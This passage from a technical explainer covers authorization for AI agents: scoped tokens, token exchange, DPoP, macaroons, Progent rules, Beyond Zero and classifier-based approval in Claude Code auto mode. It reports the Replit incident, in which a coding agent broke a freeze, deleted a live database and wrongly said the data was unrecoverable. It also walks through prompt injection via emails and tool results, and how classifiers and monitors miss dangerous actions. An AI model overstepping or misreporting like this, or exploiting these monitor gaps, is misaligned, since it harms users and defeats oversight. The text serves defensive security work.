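    "identifier": "order-4417",
    "maximumAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "80.00"}
  }
]
```

The standard requires only the `type` field, which determines what else the object may contain. The next three fields come from a small common set that any service can reuse. `maximumAmount` is not in that set, so the payment service would have to define it. The ten-minute limit stays in the token's expiry time.

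The authorization server shows Dana these details when it asks for her consent, and attaches what she approves to the token. It must refuse a request that contains a type or field it doesn't know, because a server that silently ignored `maximumAmount` would issue a token with no limit on the amount. If the token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of named fields called claims, the payment service can read the details from it. Otherwise, the service can ask the authorization server what the token covers.

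The details in the token can also be more specific than the request. In one of the standard's examples, a program asks for a medical record without knowing its number, and the user picks the record on the consent screen. An agent could likewise ask for a refund without giving an order number, and Dana would select order 4417 herself. An instruction hidden in the customer's email then couldn't change which order the token covers.

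An agent can easily ask for too much by accident, because every action listed in an object applies to every kind of data listed there. Suppose an agent needs to read contact details and write refunds. If it lists both actions and both kinds of data in one object, it also asks for permission to change the contact details. It should instead send two objects, one for reading contact details and one for writing refunds.

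The format also has no general method for deciding whether one request is narrower than another. `write` includes `read` at some services but not at others, so a broker must know a service's rules before it can narrow a token. A program must also know each service's request format in advance. That is manageable for a bank's business partner, but an agent may need to use a shop its developer has never heard of. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, draft, June 2026) proposes both a way for programs to look up a service's format and a standard error message for requests with too little detail.

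### Token exchange

A broker often starts with a token that is too broad or meant for a different service. Zalando's gateway, for example, swaps the agent's token for Dana's at each tool call. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), standardise such swaps. The broker sends the authorization server a request with these fields:

| Field | Required? | Content for Dana's refund |
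|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Yes | A fixed text that marks the request as a token exchange |
| `subject_token` | Yes | A token that represents Dana |
| `subject_token_type` | Yes | What kind of token that is |
| `actor_token` | No | A token that represents the agent |
| `actor_token_type` | Only with an actor token | What kind of token that is |
| `resource` | No | The payment service's address |
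| `audience` | No | The payment service's name, as agreed with the authorization server |
| `scope` | No | `refunds:write` |
| `requested_token_type` | No | The kind of token the broker wants back |

The request can also include the structured details. A request that names several services and several scopes is a request for every scope at every service, so a careful broker requests access to one service at a time.

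The server's reply contains the new token in `access_token`, a field name kept for historical reasons even though the token may be of another kind. `issued_token_type` gives the token's kind, `token_type` specifies how to present it, and `expires_in` gives its lifetime in seconds. The server must include `scope` if the granted scope differs from the one the broker requested. It usually leaves out `refresh_token`, which would let the broker obtain more tokens later.

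If the broker sends only Dana's token, the new token names only Dana, and the payment service can't tell the agent from her. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. If the broker also sends the agent's token, the server can issue a token that names both, which they call delegation. The agent's name goes into a claim called `act`, short for actor. When the support agent passes the work to a second agent that writes emails, one `act` claim can sit inside another:

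```json
{
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "email-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "support-agent"}
  }
}
```

Here `aud` is the service that should accept the token and `sub` is the person it represents. The outer `act` names the agent that is acting now, and the inner one names the agent before it, so the log can list the person and the program separately. But the standard requires a service to base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main claims. Earlier actors are informational, so a mail service can't refuse a request because a distrusted agent handled it two steps ago.

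Another claim, `may_act`, controls who can make the exchange. If Dana's token lists the support agent in this claim, the server can refuse any other program that tries to act for her. The server should also make the requesting program prove its identity. Otherwise, a thief could trade one stolen token for several others.

The server's policy, not the exchange itself, determines whether the new token is narrower than the old one. The two tokens are generally not linked, which complicates revocation.

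### Proof of possession

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell et al., RFC 9449) describes a way to make a stolen token useless on its own.

1. The program that will use the token creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public key with its request for a token.
2. The authorization server ties the token to that public key.
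3. For every call to the payment service, the program signs a fresh proof with the private key.
4. The payment service checks the signature and confirms that the key is the one tied to the token.

The proof covers only part of the refund request.

| Part of the request | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|
| The method, here `POST` | Yes |
| The address, here the payment service's refund page | Yes |
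| The token | Yes, as a hash |
| The time and a unique number for the proof | Yes |
| Anything after a question mark in the address | No |
| The body, here "order 4417, 80 euros" | No |
| The other headers | No |

So the signature leaves out the two facts that matter most to Dana. An attacker who controls a gateway that decrypts traffic between the agent and the payment service could change 80 euros to 800, and the proof would still be valid. Fett and colleagues left out the body to keep DPoP simple, and they rely on the encrypted connection to protect the body. That is reasonable when a program connects directly to a service, but a firm with a broker has often put a gateway in between.

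If the token's structured details limit the refund to 80 euros, the payment service refuses a request for 800, regardless of what the proof covers. SUDP addresses the same problem by having Dana's phone sign a hash of the whole operation.

An attacker could also capture a complete refund request and send it again. The service can prevent this by storing each proof's unique number for as long as it would accept the proof and rejecting any repeats, though that is harder when several machines handle requests at the same address and don't share records.

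DPoP does much less against a hijacked agent. If the private key is in a file the agent can read, an injected instruction can make the agent send it to the attacker along with the token. If the key is in secure hardware, the attacker can't copy it but may still get the agent to sign requests. The attacker can also have the agent sign proofs with future dates, then use them later from another computer. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who does this to avoid the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this reuse by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service supplied.

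### Macaroons

With token exchange, only the authorization server can narrow a token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can narrow without asking anyone. Attenuation means narrowing a credential before passing it on, so that the receiver can do no more than the giver.

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions and one signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a keyed hash function, which turns a key and a message into a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, or work out the key from the value. Let *K* be a root key that only the payment service knows, *id* the macaroon's identifier, and *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on the restrictions. Then

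*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

*s*<sub>i</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>i−1</sub>, *c*<sub>i</sub>)

Each signature is the key used to compute the next one, and the macaroon carries only the last. Suppose the payment service gives the broker a macaroon that allows reading and refunding any order, and the broker adds two restrictions for Dana's task.

| Step | Restrictions listed | Signature |
|---|---|---|
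| The payment service creates the macaroon | None | *s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*K*, *id*) |
| The broker adds the order | order = 4417 | *s*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>0</sub>, "order = 4417") |
| The broker adds the amount | order = 4417, refund ≤ 80 EUR | *s*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>1</sub>, "refund ≤ 80 EUR") |

The deadline would be a third restriction, added in the same way. The agent receives only the last version and sends it with the refund request. The payment service finds *K*, recomputes the chain from the identifier and the listed restrictions, and compares the result with the signature. It then checks that the request meets every restriction. If it doesn't recognise a restriction, it can't confirm that the request meets it, so it refuses the request.

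Suppose the agent wants to remove the 80-euro limit. It would have to present the restriction "order = 4417" with the signature *s*<sub>1</sub>, but it has only *s*<sub>2</sub>, and nobody can work back from *s*<sub>2</sub> to *s*<sub>1</sub>. Changing 80 to 800 fails for the same reason, because computing the new signature also requires *s*<sub>1</sub>. The agent can add a restriction, because that requires only *s*<sub>2</sub>: *s*<sub>3</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>2</sub>, *c*<sub>3</sub>). But adding "refund ≤ 800 EUR" doesn't raise the limit, because the 80-euro restriction must still be met.

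The limit holds only if the agent never sees an earlier version of the macaroon. If the broker writes *s*<sub>1</sub> to a log that the agent can read, the agent can rebuild the macaroon without the limit.

A restriction can also require confirmation from another service. For example, the broker could add "a manager has agreed, according to the approval service". The agent would then fetch a second macaroon from the approval service. The agent's software ties this macaroon to the first before sending both, so that a dishonest recipient can't reuse the confirmation elsewhere.

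The main drawback is that only the payment service can check its macaroons, because checking requires *K*, and anyone with *K* can create a macaroon with no restrictions. Birgisson and colleagues outline a variant with public keys that avoids this. *Macaroons* (Madden, 2024), a talk on using them with OAuth, gave the lack of a standard as another reason not to adopt them. Madden also showed that familiar OAuth fields can serve as restrictions. For example, a holder can add an earlier expiry time, and the earliest one applies.

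### An agent that hires another agent

Suppose the support agent asks a second agent to write the email, which requires seeing the order. The support agent adds "operation = read" and a five-minute deadline to the macaroon, then passes it on. The second agent can now read order 4417 and do nothing else at the payment service. If the customer's email contains an instruction to issue a refund and the second agent tries to follow it, the payment service will refuse.

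The cryptography prevents the second agent from widening the macaroon's permissions but doesn't force the first agent to narrow them, so a hijacked support agent could hand over its own macaroon unchanged. The firm can avoid this by having the broker issue the second agent's credential, but then the agents have to ask the broker for it. The payment service also can't tell from a plain macaroon which agents have handled it.

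*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes an Agent Identity Protocol whose credential, an "invocation-bound capability token", can be a chain of signed blocks. The first block comes from the person or system that starts the task, and sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of handovers. Each agent that passes the token on adds a block that names the giver and the receiver, states the purpose and can only narrow the permissions. The last agent may add a block with the result and the cost. In one example, a coordinating agent may use every tool and spend $5. It gives a research agent two tools and $0.50, and the research agent gives a helper one tool and $0.10. Services check the blocks with public keys, so they can't forge a token, whereas anyone who holds a macaroon's root key can.

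The budget limits each token but doesn't track total spending, so a helper with a 10-cent token could spend 10 cents several times unless the software that runs the agents keeps count.

Prakash tested six kinds of attack, 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. The other two broke rules that AIP introduced, a maximum number of handovers and a required purpose, so the comparison was bound to favour AIP. The speed results are more informative. AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds of a two-agent task that took about 2.7 seconds. AIP doesn't stop an agent from misusing the permissions it has, or a thief from replaying a token before it expires.

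Token exchange can record who delegated to whom in nested `act` claims, although the authorization server may leave them out. Prakash also argues that token exchange leaves no such record, which overstates the problem. AIP's clearer advantage is that an agent can narrow its own token without contacting a server.

### Restrictions lost in translation

A grant can pass through several forms before it reaches the service, and each conversion can drop a restriction. Zhou and Zhang state the condition for a conversion that keeps the policy's meaning. Let *P* be the approved policy, *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that implement it, and *E*(*M*(*P*)) everything those controls allow. The function α restates these effects in the policy's own terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows. Then the condition is

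α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

In words, every effect that the credentials and rules allow must be one that the policy allows.

Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one approved summary to Alice. The policy correctly records both the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. If the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service checks the credential, finds it genuine and delivers the message. Every component has followed its own rules, but the condition fails because the credential allows the agent to send the summary to Bob and the policy does not. The system can fix this by giving the mail service the missing restrictions to check, or by having a broker check the recipient and content before the request reaches the mail service.

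Dana's grant can be tested in the same way.

| Dana's limit | Plain scope | Structured request | Macaroon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only order 4417 | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Ten minutes | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| No single refund above 80 euros | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| No more than 80 euros in total | Lost | Lost unless someone keeps count | Lost unless someone keeps count |

The last row is easy to miss. The customer paid 120 euros for the order, so the agent could refund 80 euros and then another 40. Each refund is below the limit in the credential, but together they exceed what Dana allowed. For limits like this, Zhou and Zhang apply the condition to whole histories of operations. The broker or the payment service has to reserve the 80 euros in a single step before the first refund goes out, so that two agents can't both reserve the same money.

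The condition only rules out credentials that permit more than the policy allows. A credential that permits nothing would satisfy it, and so would a perfect translation of a policy based on a misunderstanding of what Dana meant.

Testing the condition also requires knowing what each tool can do. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which list the data a tool may read or send, who may receive it and what the tool may change. Someone has to keep these contracts current. If the refund tool starts sending copies of each order to an outside analytics firm, an old grant may no longer cover what it does, even though the tool's name and inputs are the same.

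### The standards in late 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which accompanied the latest release on 28 July. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the release's rules for credentials, but developers can choose whether to support authorization. In a 2025 scan that Prakash cites, the security company Knostic found that none of about 2,000 MCP servers had authentication.

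The rules, where developers do use them, protect well against misdirected tokens. A program requesting a token must specify which server it is for. That server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass along tokens it receives. This prevents some confused-deputy attacks, in which a server uses a token at a service that the user never meant it to reach.

Limits within a server are much coarser. Under MCP's core rules, scopes express these limits and clients send bearer tokens. The rules' list of supporting standards doesn't include structured requests, token exchange or DPoP. Optional extensions can add other mechanisms, and a tool server can always check the amount itself. But a broker can't assume an unfamiliar MCP server has a field for Dana's 80 euros, so it should check the amount before forwarding the call.

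MCP's way of adding permissions also tends to make tokens broader over time. If an agent's token lacks a scope that a request requires, the server should reply with the required scopes. The agent's software then requests a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before. This avoids interruptions, but an agent that first reads an order and then refunds it ends up with one token for both. If separate steps should have separate tokens, the broker has to arrange that itself.

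These rules don't cover tools that run as local programs, which take their credentials from the environment they run in. On a laptop, the agent may be able to read the same environment, including the credentials a broker is supposed to keep from it.

The IETF has published standards for structured requests, token exchange and DPoP, while proposals there specifically for agents are still drafts. Prakash reviewed several of these drafts in March 2026.

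| Draft | What it offers | What Prakash found missing |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | A model for agent authentication that combines OAuth with existing standards for identifying programs | A finished authorization section, which still contained the placeholder "TODO Security" |
| WIMSE draft for agents | A credential that ties an agent's identity to its owner's | Support for chains of several agents |
| Agentic JWT | Claims designed for agents | A way for the holder to narrow a token |
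| Transaction Tokens for Agents | The names of the person and the agent, carried from service to service within one organisation | Rules for narrowing, and use between organisations |

Prakash has a rival proposal, AIP, so the last column is not a neutral assessment. The drafts may also have changed since. Prakash has also submitted AIP to the IETF as an individual draft, dated 19 August. Another draft from April, IETF's *AIP* (2026), uses the same initials for a different design. It requires services to check every credential against a registry at every interaction, whereas Prakash's tokens are meant to work without a central server.

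NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. A conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses and describes the demonstration as planned. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the comments, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites more on a rolling basis.

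## Decisions by fixed rules and by models

Before a broker can issue a credential for Dana's refund, its decision point has to approve the request. Asking Dana every time would save her little work, and people who see many prompts tend to approve them out of habit. To decide without asking anyone, the broker can compare the request with rules that someone fixed in advance, or have an AI model judge whether the request is acceptable.

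### A policy for the refund

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system of the same name that checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules. Each rule concerns one tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments, which are the values the agent fills in when it calls the tool. In simplified notation, a policy for Dana's refund could look like this:

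```
forbid  refund      when amount > 200
allow   get_order   when order = 4417
allow   refund      when order = 4417 and amount <= 80
allow   send_email  when recipient = any address
```

The shop applies the first rule to every task, and the other three are for this task only. The last is broad because Dana didn't give the customer's address, so the agent has to find it by looking up the order.

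When the agent proposes a tool call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls. The first rule whose conditions match determines the outcome. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call.

| Proposed call | Rule that fits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 80 euros on order 4417 | Third | Runs |
| Refund 800 euros on order 4417 | First | Blocked |
| Refund 60 euros on order 3902 | None | Blocked |
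| Export the customer table | None | Blocked |

When a rule blocks a call, the agent by default receives an error message with the reason and can try something else. A rule can also end the run or refer the call to the user. The check doesn't use a model, so a persuasive email can't change the result as long as the policy stays the same.

### The Replit database

An instruction in an agent's prompt can look much like one of these rules, but the agent can still disobey it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his public posts, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent still ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored,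 but he recovered it.

The freeze existed only as text that the model read. The agent's access still allowed it to delete the database, and nothing between the agent and the database checked for a freeze. As Silverlock puts it, "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." In this case, the agent crossed the boundary with no attacker involved.

It would have been simple to enforce the freeze with a rule forbidding every command that changes the live database, or with a read-only credential issued by the broker. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and live databases. This is also an enforced limit, since the agent can still make the mistake but only on a copy.

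### Widening the policy

In Progent, a language model writes the policy for each task from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an outsider wrote. After each tool call, a model checks whether the policy might need to change, without seeing the tool's result. It reads the result and proposes a new policy only if it decides that a change might be needed.

Progent then compares the two policies using an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a set of logical conditions can ever be true together. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows, and *P*′ the proposed policy. The solver checks whether

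*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

If this holds, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, so Progent treats the change as a narrowing and applies it at once. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs a person's approval, unless a setting accepts or refuses expansions automatically.

In Dana's task, the agent looks up the order and finds the customer's address. The model proposes replacing "any address" with that one, which narrows the policy. The agent then reads the customer's email with its hidden instruction. Suppose the instruction also misleads the model into proposing to allow refunds on every earlier order. The solver finds a call that only the new policy would allow, such as a refund on order 3902, so the change must wait for approval.

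Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that without approval, the set of allowed calls can only shrink. The guarantee is real but depends heavily on the first policy. If the agent had read the malicious email before looking up the order, the model could have narrowed "any address" to the attacker's address. The solver would have accepted that change too, because the first policy already allowed email to anyone and so the change granted nothing new.

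### How well Progent did

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates everyday work in banking, Slack, travel booking and office software, and plants malicious instructions in material the agent reads. ASB does something similar for ten other kinds of agent. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also wrote the policies. The task completion figures below come from *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026), which summarizes Progent's revised evaluation.

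| Measure | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Successful attacks, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| Tasks completed during an attack, AgentDojo | 54.0% | 61.3% |

With Progent's rules in place, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by about three percentage points. Under attack, the agent completed more tasks with Progent than without it, probably because it returns to the user's task when a malicious call fails.

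These results come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user, so the solver's check stopped nothing in those runs. The low attack rate came from the policies that GPT-4o wrote, so it is partly evidence for a model's judgement. The first policy, with no updates, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer's workload would be modest.

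Attacks aimed at the update step, such as a planted instruction to permit all tools, raised the attack success rate only slightly. Progent also helped agents whose models already resisted most attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to book a different, legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could simply change it, and that a person couldn't tell the difference either. That may be right, but the exclusion matters because rules on calls can't stop these attacks, which use only calls the task needs.

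Later tests of fixed rules had more mixed results. *AgentBouncer*, a November 2026 paper on coding agents, tested AgentSpec, a different rule system, and found that it both missed attacks and blocked harmless work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Progent and nine other defences in changing environments. Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation at steps such as requesting a one-time password by email, which lowered task completion considerably. A low completion rate in such a test can therefore result from agents stopping to ask for confirmation as well as from strict rules.

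### What the rules miss

Zhou and Zhang observe that a rule can express only what its available conditions and observations cover. The refund policy can test whether the amount is at most 80 euros, but not whether the lamp was really broken or whether the customer has made the same complaint to three other shops. Like the limits in a credential, it also can't enforce a total unless something keeps count.

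The email rule has a different gap, since it fixes who receives the message but places no condition on the text. Singh and Srinivasa show how this can leak secrets in a small experiment with a coding agent that uploads status reports to an approved service. In the attacks, planted text told the agent to include a secret. A sandbox with no network access prevented all harm, but half of the harmless tasks in the larger set failed. When a component outside the sandbox forwarded requests to the approved service, the uploads worked again, including those that contained secrets.

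An added check refused any upload containing a complete line from a sensitive file. It allowed all the harmless work, but two attacks got past it by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. In a separate test, a stricter check that accepted only one exact text stopped both attacks, but it also rejected two harmless reports because their formatting differed. Allowing for formatting differences fixed those rejections. These were tiny tests with one model, but spam filters involve a similar trade-off between missing harmful messages and blocking harmless ones.

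Code is even harder to control with rules on calls. In one attack in *AgentBouncer* (2026), the agent runs a malicious tool called `validate_patch`, which appears to check a code change. The call looks harmless, and a rule that allows the tool also allows whatever it does while running. AgentBouncer therefore checks the requests that running programs make to the operating system, and uses a model to decide the doubtful ones.

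AgentBouncer let 36 of 340 attacks through, two of them because it reused an earlier approval without consulting the model again. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this shortcut in 1975. In normal work, AgentBouncer wrongly denied at least one request in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of calls failed as a result.

### Who writes the rules

In Progent, both people and a model write the rules. The shop, the agent's developer and Dana can each add standing rules, ranked by priority, and the model's rules for a task can't override them. For AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues themselves decided which tools were harmless enough to allow in every task. On ASB, handwritten rules reduced successful attacks to zero. The model's policies had failed there mostly because the attackers' tools had names and descriptions very close to those of the genuine tools, and telling them apart takes outside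 knowledge.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on handwritten rules being correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when they write them. It also warns that a malicious tool result could lead the update step to loosen the limits. The solver protects against this only if whoever approves expansions is paying attention.

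Other systems try to save people the work of writing rules. ShieldAgent, which Zhou and Zhang include in their survey, extracts rules from an organisation's policy documents. But if the policy is to be generous with refunds for loyal customers, a model or an engineer still has to turn "generous" into a number.

### Google's Beyond Zero

In Beyond Zero, which Valente and Zalewski described in May 2026, fixed rules set a minimum that always applies. In addition, a set of AI components called a reasoning engine judges whether a particular action is safe given what Google knows about the requester and the data.

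Most of that knowledge must be prepared in advance, because lengthy reasoning would take too long while a request waits. Models process personnel files, project records and documents to establish who belongs to which team, how sensitive each document is, and what each person is supposed to be working on. A fast check uses these facts, while a slower analysis looks for patterns, such as someone opening 500% more files than their colleagues.

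The engine can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge. A challenge requires more evidence, such as a written reason, a touch on a security key or a manager's approval. If the warning signs are serious enough, the engine can impose a containment, which withdraws some or all of a person's access until they pass a further check or the security team lifts the containment.

Valente and Zalewski's main example is an internal agent called SalesGenie, which may read sales reports.

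1. SalesGenie tries to query a highly sensitive planning document in Google Drive.
2. The older BeyondCorp check looks at the agent and the person who prompted it. Both have valid certificates and may read sales reports, so it allows the access.
3. The reasoning engine finds that this person works only on financial-services customers in the Northeast. The person has also recently tried to reach data unrelated to that work, which has raised their risk score.
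4. The document is classed as Highly Confidential, and normally only the strategy and finance teams use it.
5. A policy requires a matching work assignment for such documents. The person has none, so the engine issues two challenges. The person must confirm that they intended the access, and then get approval from the team that owns the document.
6. The person fails the challenges. Meanwhile the slower analysis has gone through their recent activity and might find signs of attempted data theft. The engine then contains them, in most cases without consulting the security team.

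The first challenge would help against prompt injection, since a person whose agent had been hijacked could answer that they never asked for the document.

This example depends heavily on a fixed rule. An administrator could write a requirement like the one in step 5 in Progent. The rule relies on models to determine how sensitive the document is and what the person is working on. If a model had classed the document as routine, the rule would not have applied.

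Valente and Zalewski give no measurements. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, July 2026) reports that early prototypes and deployments at Google were getting better at detecting abuse of access, but it gives no figures either.

### Predicting what the user would allow

A model can also estimate how a particular user would answer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study in which 205 people trained an imaginary personal assistant. In each of 20 scenarios, participants chose whether the assistant could share specific data with a specific tool. The options were always, just this once, not this time, and never. A quarter of the scenarios included data that the task didn't need.

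Several factors affected the answers:

- **The area of life.** On average, participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment and 22.2% of those about finance.
- **The data itself.** Participants withheld their social security number in 46.3% of the cases that required it, but almost always shared details of meetings.
- **The person.** Older participants gave fewer permanent permissions, and people who knew and used AI more gave more of them.
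- **What they thought the task needed.** When participants wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time.

People were fairly consistent within one area, and their answers often resembled other participants'. Wu and colleagues used both patterns to build a predictor, which gives a language model the user's past decisions and recommendations based on users who decided similarly. It matched the user's decision 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when only high-confidence predictions were used, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so a broker would need another way to handle the rest.

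The 85.1% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always allowed sharing would have been right about 69% of the time on the test data. Without any history of the user's decisions, the predictor did slightly worse than that, at 66.9%. Adding history from one to four queries raised its score by 10.8 points. Even the full version would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the user had chosen never to share it.

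The test also excluded all "just this once" and "not this time" answers, which on average made up more than half of the answers. Those are presumably the cases where people hesitated and where a wrong guess is most likely. Even a perfect predictor would reproduce its users' mistakes. Participants shared unnecessary data much more often than they withheld necessary data, so a predictor trained on their choices learns to overshare too.

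### Anthropic's auto mode

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is probably the most widely used example of a model that approves actions. It replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules let some actions through without a check, including reading files and editing files inside the project folder. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about it step by step and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in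 a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to turn to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the tools returned. Anthropic removes the explanations because, like Hartman, it doesn't want the agent to argue its way to an approval. It removes the tool results because injected instructions arrive in them. At Dana's support desk, such a classifier would receive her request and a proposed refund on order 3902, but not the email that prompted it.

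Anthropic published error rates of both kinds:

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, of 52 real cases where the agent overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the full classifier would wrongly block about 400 harmless ones and allow 17 of the 100 dangerous ones. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, while a missed action might delete a colleague's work.

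In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

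Later results are better, at least on Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands (89%), far more than the human testers did. The safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking the classifier, which missed 12% of attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

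In a third test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because even without auto mode only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a very different number from an outside test of 128 scenarios, which varied, among other things, how many objects an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, or 81.0%, and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. One reason it allowed so many is that 93 of the 253 actions, such as edits inside the project folder, never reached the classifier. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that did reach it.

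The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it probably predates the August improvements, and another Claude model did much of the grading. Even so, the gap between 17% and 81% shows how much an error rate depends on the choice of test cases. The classifier has to guess more when a request is vague, such as "sort out the complaint".

Anthropic has since added a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company, which the classifier may never approve. The outcome for these actions is now fixed, as it would be under a rule, but a model still has to recognise them.

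### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

Companies often require one person to propose a risky operation and another to approve it. Gekker and colleagues argue that this protection weakens when AI agents fill both roles. Two people know different things and tend to make different mistakes, whereas two models trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots, and the same malicious text may fool both.

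Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a bad request with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. The probability that both miss it is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each miss one request in ten and their errors are independent, they both miss the same request 1% of the time. That rises to 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if the correlation is 1, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing.

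Gekker and colleagues don't measure the correlation, and Anthropic's figures offer only a hint of it. The classifier, a Claude model that reviews a Claude agent, missed 17% of the real actions in which the agent had overstepped, but only 5.7% of the artificial leaks. One possible explanation is that the classifier may misread instructions in the same way as the agent. But 52 cases is a small sample, the two sets contain different kinds of action, and a human reviewer might also have interpreted "clean up the PR" broadly.

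Hiding the tool results from the classifier removes one reason it might make the same mistake as the agent, since an injected email can't mislead it directly. The two could still make the same mistakes because their training was similar. A different company's model might help more, though it would have learned from much of the same internet text. A fixed rule fails for quite different reasons from a model, so where someone can write one, it makes a better second check than another model.

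### Shrinking the permissions or judging the request

Silverlock and Google both want a decision on every action an agent takes, but they disagree about how much of that decision to leave to a model. Silverlock wants to reduce what an agent can do until there is little left to judge. A model that judges intent has to infer it from text, and an attacker can write some of that text to influence the verdict, just as they can influence the agent.

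How far this applies depends on what the model reads. The facts that decided the SalesGenie case came from work assignments and document classifications, which a customer's email can't change. But Beyond Zero also takes in logs of agents' prompts and plans, which an email can influence. Anthropic avoids most of this influence by keeping such text from its classifier, but the classifier then can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a list from one it made up.

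Valente and Zalewski argue against relying on fixed rules, on the grounds that a company changes faster than anyone can rewrite them. Suppose a colleague falls ill at noon and Dana takes over the German customers. A rule that lists her region would block refunds for those customers until an administrator edits it. An engine that follows work assignments could adjust within minutes.

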